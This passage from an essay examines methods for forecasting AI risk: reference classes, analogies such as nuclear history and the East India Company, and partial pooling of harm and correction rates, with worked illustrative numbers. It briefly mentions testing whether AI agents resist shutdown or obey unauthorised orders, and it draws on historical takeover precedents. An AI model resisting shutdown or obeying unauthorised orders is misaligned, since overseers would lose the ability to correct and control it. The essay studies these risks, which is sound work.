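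In a comment replying to AgentMa, Vivek S argues that past technologies are a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor one to whether it will automate all mental work, because it is much clearer how AI could do that than it ever was for electricity or television. For the risk of human disempowerment, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual argument, but accepts that people easily confuse themselves that way.

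This seems about right, though experiments could help answer some of the questions labelled "conceptual". Researchers can't repeat the arrival of a more intelligent species, but they can test whether AI agents resist shutdown, obey unauthorised orders or report one another.

### Saying which method one is using

People often call a forecast from history "the outside view" and reasoning from the details of the case an "inside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, recommended dropping both terms. Kokotajlo wrote that the outside view originally meant forecasting from the statistics of a reference class, a method with good evidence behind it. People had since extended the term to trend extrapolation, trust in experts, averages of several methods, and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Kokotajlo guessed that only a fifth of uses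 still involved a reference class, so the other methods were getting undue credibility from the evidence for reference-class forecasting.

Kokotajlo also objected to the idea that forecasters must take the outside view of advanced AI because nobody has seen it before. Reference classes work best when there have been many similar cases, so a lack of precedents is a reason to rely on them less. Kokotajlo likened an analogy to a reference class with lower standards, because it allows fewer cases and looser similarities.

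The evidence about AI looks more modest when one names the methods:

| Evidence | Method |
|---|---|
| Average adoption lag of 31 technologies | Reference class |
| Share of introduced mammals that become invasive | Reference class for mammals, analogy for AI |
| The East India Company's resistance to Parliament | Analogy with a single case |
| Growth in the share of working hours that involve AI | Trend extrapolation |
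| Steinhardt's extra 10 percentage points of risk from AI | Judgement, informed by past catastrophes |
| Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction | A mixture, including judgement and past frequencies |

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought that banning the term went too far, since people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" as well, and suggested asking people what they mean by it instead. Another reader kept both terms because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Asking people what they mean would be enough here, because it would stop someone from presenting a feeling that AI disaster is far-fetched as a count of past disasters.

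### How comparisons come to suit a conclusion

A forecaster who names their method can still choose cases that lead to the answer they want. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) matches thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases where something similar did serious harm. Its examples of takeover include Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, rabbits in Australia and the East India Company.

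This collection achieves Miller's main aim of showing that the fears resemble real events. Like Steinhardt's list of the worst killers, it can't show how likely such events are, because it leaves out the cases that ended well. The Company's history alone includes both outcomes, since it lost a war against the Mughals and conquered Bengal seventy years later. Miller later agreed that including successful defences would have made the article stronger.

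A single history can also support different conclusions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and finds that researchers pick different episodes for different purposes. Some study the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Others use Cold War deterrence to argue that rival states could threaten one another's AI infrastructure, or use President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme to propose sharing the benefits of AI with countries that accept controls.

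The researchers also draw different lessons from the same episode. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Some see the plan as a warning that rivals will refuse any agreement that locks in one country's lead. Others are encouraged that great powers seriously discussed giving up control of such a technology.

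Hatz does not accuse these researchers of bias, and argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states, examples of what to avoid, and the confidence to discuss ambitious proposals. It is also useful to know which nuclear policies would clearly fail for AI. These uses are reasonable, but they don't produce a base rate. There has been only one nuclear age, and using its outcome as an estimate for AI would require the two technologies to be closely similar, which Hatz's other uses do not.

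Nuclear weapons are one of many possible comparisons. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes the policy concerns each one highlights. Lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, with very different consequences for whether they are legal. Regulators who think of AI as a product tend to apply product-safety law, which does not address risks during development, when the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

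Word choice can influence what people think without determining it. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 study in which most participants preferred law-and-order measures against crime, whether they had read about it as a "beast" or a "virus". The majority was smaller among those who read "virus", who gave more weight to measures like those used in public health.

An analogy can be badly wrong when a forecaster uses it to estimate a probability. The institute holds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which may be true when the analogy helps a legislator notice a problem.

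Analogies are also hard to avoid. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of an "analogy trap", in which governments apply inherited categories to AI and end up with contradictory policies. It proposes treating AI as an actor in society alongside states, firms and individuals, but it too uses an analogy, comparing AI to an 800-pound gorilla.

A better safeguard is to write down the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. For example, a forecaster could include every chartered company that had its own army, or every mammal that people brought to a new continent. Critics could still object to the rule, but they would know the forecaster had not left out inconvenient cases.

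### Partial pooling

Once a forecaster has chosen a class, partial pooling combines its base rate with the agents' own record. A tutorial for the statistical software Stan explains the method with the records of 18 American baseball players in 1970. After 45 turns at bat each, Roberto Clemente had made a hit 40 per cent of the time and Max Alvis 16 per cent. The group average was 27 per cent.

Complete pooling treats the players as identical and predicts 27 per cent for everyone. With no pooling, each player's forecast depends only on his own 45 turns at bat. Partial pooling gives a forecast between the two. Over the rest of the season, Clemente got a hit 35 per cent of the time and Alvis 20 per cent, so the difference between them was real but smaller than in their early records.

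For a new technology, the calculation is

estimate = (own events + *k* × historical rate) / (own trials + *k*).

Here *k* is the number of trials the historical record is worth. This is again the general form of Laplace's rule, with a starting distribution based on history instead of ignorance.

Suppose three of ten large deployments of AI agents cause a serious harmful surprise, and the rate for past technologies was 5 per cent. All numbers in this calculation and the next are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

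| Value of *k* | Weight on the historical rate | Estimate for the next deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | None | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 90 | 90% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited (complete pooling) | 100% | 5% |

The right value of *k* depends on how much technologies differ from one another. If they have all had nearly the same rate of harm, a new one probably will too, and three bad results in ten are mostly bad luck. If their rates have varied widely, the new one's own results deserve more attention. When the rates follow a Beta distribution, their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is

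√[rate × (1 − rate) / (*k* + 1)].

With a historical rate of 5 per cent, *k* = 90 means that the rates of past technologies were typically within about 2 percentage points of the average, while *k* = 10 means they were typically within about 7. Part of the argument over whether AI is different therefore depends on how much earlier technologies differed from one another, which historians could investigate.

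The formula still assumes that AI belongs somewhere in the historical range, and a very bad record would cast doubt on that. If each deployment independently had a 5 per cent chance of serious harm, three or more in ten would cause such harm only about 1 per cent of the time. A forecaster who had chosen *k* = 90 and then saw such a record should question whether the reference class was right.

However, deployments of the same model are not independent. If the correlation between any two of the ten deployments is 0.5, the ten together provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent deployments. The estimate then falls from 17.5 to 8.8 per cent with *k* = 10, and from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent with *k* = 90.

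Drug regulators deal with a similar problem when a company wants to use old results in the analysis of a new trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, describes two diabetes drugs for which the analysis of children's trials drew on results from adults. Reviewers knew that type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children, but judged the underlying disease similar enough to justify using the adult results.

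The reviewers' reasoning is a good model for forecasts about AI, because they asked whether the differences between children and adults would change the drug's effect and did not require the two groups to be alike in every respect. The guidance also mentions cancer trials in which the analysis tries to allow for changes in patients' results over time, as a forecaster would have to allow for changes between AI models. But regulators can usually learn within a few years whether a drug works in children, while a forecaster who applies a rate of extinction from past inventions to AI will never be able to check it that way.

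### Changing only the chance of correction

So far the calculation has produced only a rate of harmful surprises. How much damage lasts also depends on the chance that people correct each one in time. Suppose there are 100 further deployments, and that each harmful surprise does one unit of lasting damage unless people correct it in time. The expected lasting harm is

100 × estimated rate × (1 − chance of timely correction).

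| Chance of timely correction | Lasting harm if *k* = 90 (rate 7.5%) | Lasting harm if *k* = 10 (rate 17.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.075 units | 0.175 units |
| 90% | 0.75 units | 1.75 units |
| 80% | 1.5 units | 3.5 units |
| 50% | 3.75 units | 8.75 units |

Reducing *k* from 90 to 10, which represents a serious disagreement about history, slightly more than doubles the lasting harm. Reducing the chance of correction from 90 to 50 per cent multiplies it by five. Even a small decline matters a lot when correction is very reliable, since a fall from 99 to 90 per cent multiplies the lasting harm by ten. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how often AI will cause harm and still disagree widely about how much harm will last.

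Speed affects the chance of correction, but only relative to the speed of the response. Suppose that a harm takes an average of *H* days to become irreversible and that people take an average of *C* days to correct it. If each process has a constant chance of finishing on any given day, the chance that correction comes first is about

*H* / (*H* + *C*).

With ten years for the harm and one year for the response, this is 91 per cent. If AI made the harm ten times faster and the response stayed the same, the figure would fall to 50 per cent. If AI made both ten times faster, the figure would return to 91 per cent, but governments and companies would have to reach decisions ten times faster too.

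A forecaster can partially pool the chance of correction separately, with its own value of *k*. Suppose that people corrected 90 per cent of past harms in time but only two of the first five from AI agents. With *k* = 45, the estimated chance of correction for the next harm is 85 per cent. With *k* = 5, it is 65 per cent, which more than doubles the chance that the harm lasts. A forecaster who thinks AI resembles earlier technologies in how often it causes harm, but not in how easily people can correct the harm, should use a large *k* for the rate of harm and a small one for correction.

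An average chance of correction can understate lasting harm when the worst harms are corrected less often than the rest. Suppose there are ten harms. Nine do one unit of damage each, and people always correct them in time. The tenth does 100 units, and people correct it in time only half the time. The average chance of correction is 95 per cent, and applying it to the total of 109 units would suggest about 5 units of lasting harm, when the expected figure is 50. The most severe harms therefore need their own correction rate, even though they have the fewest past cases from which to estimate one.
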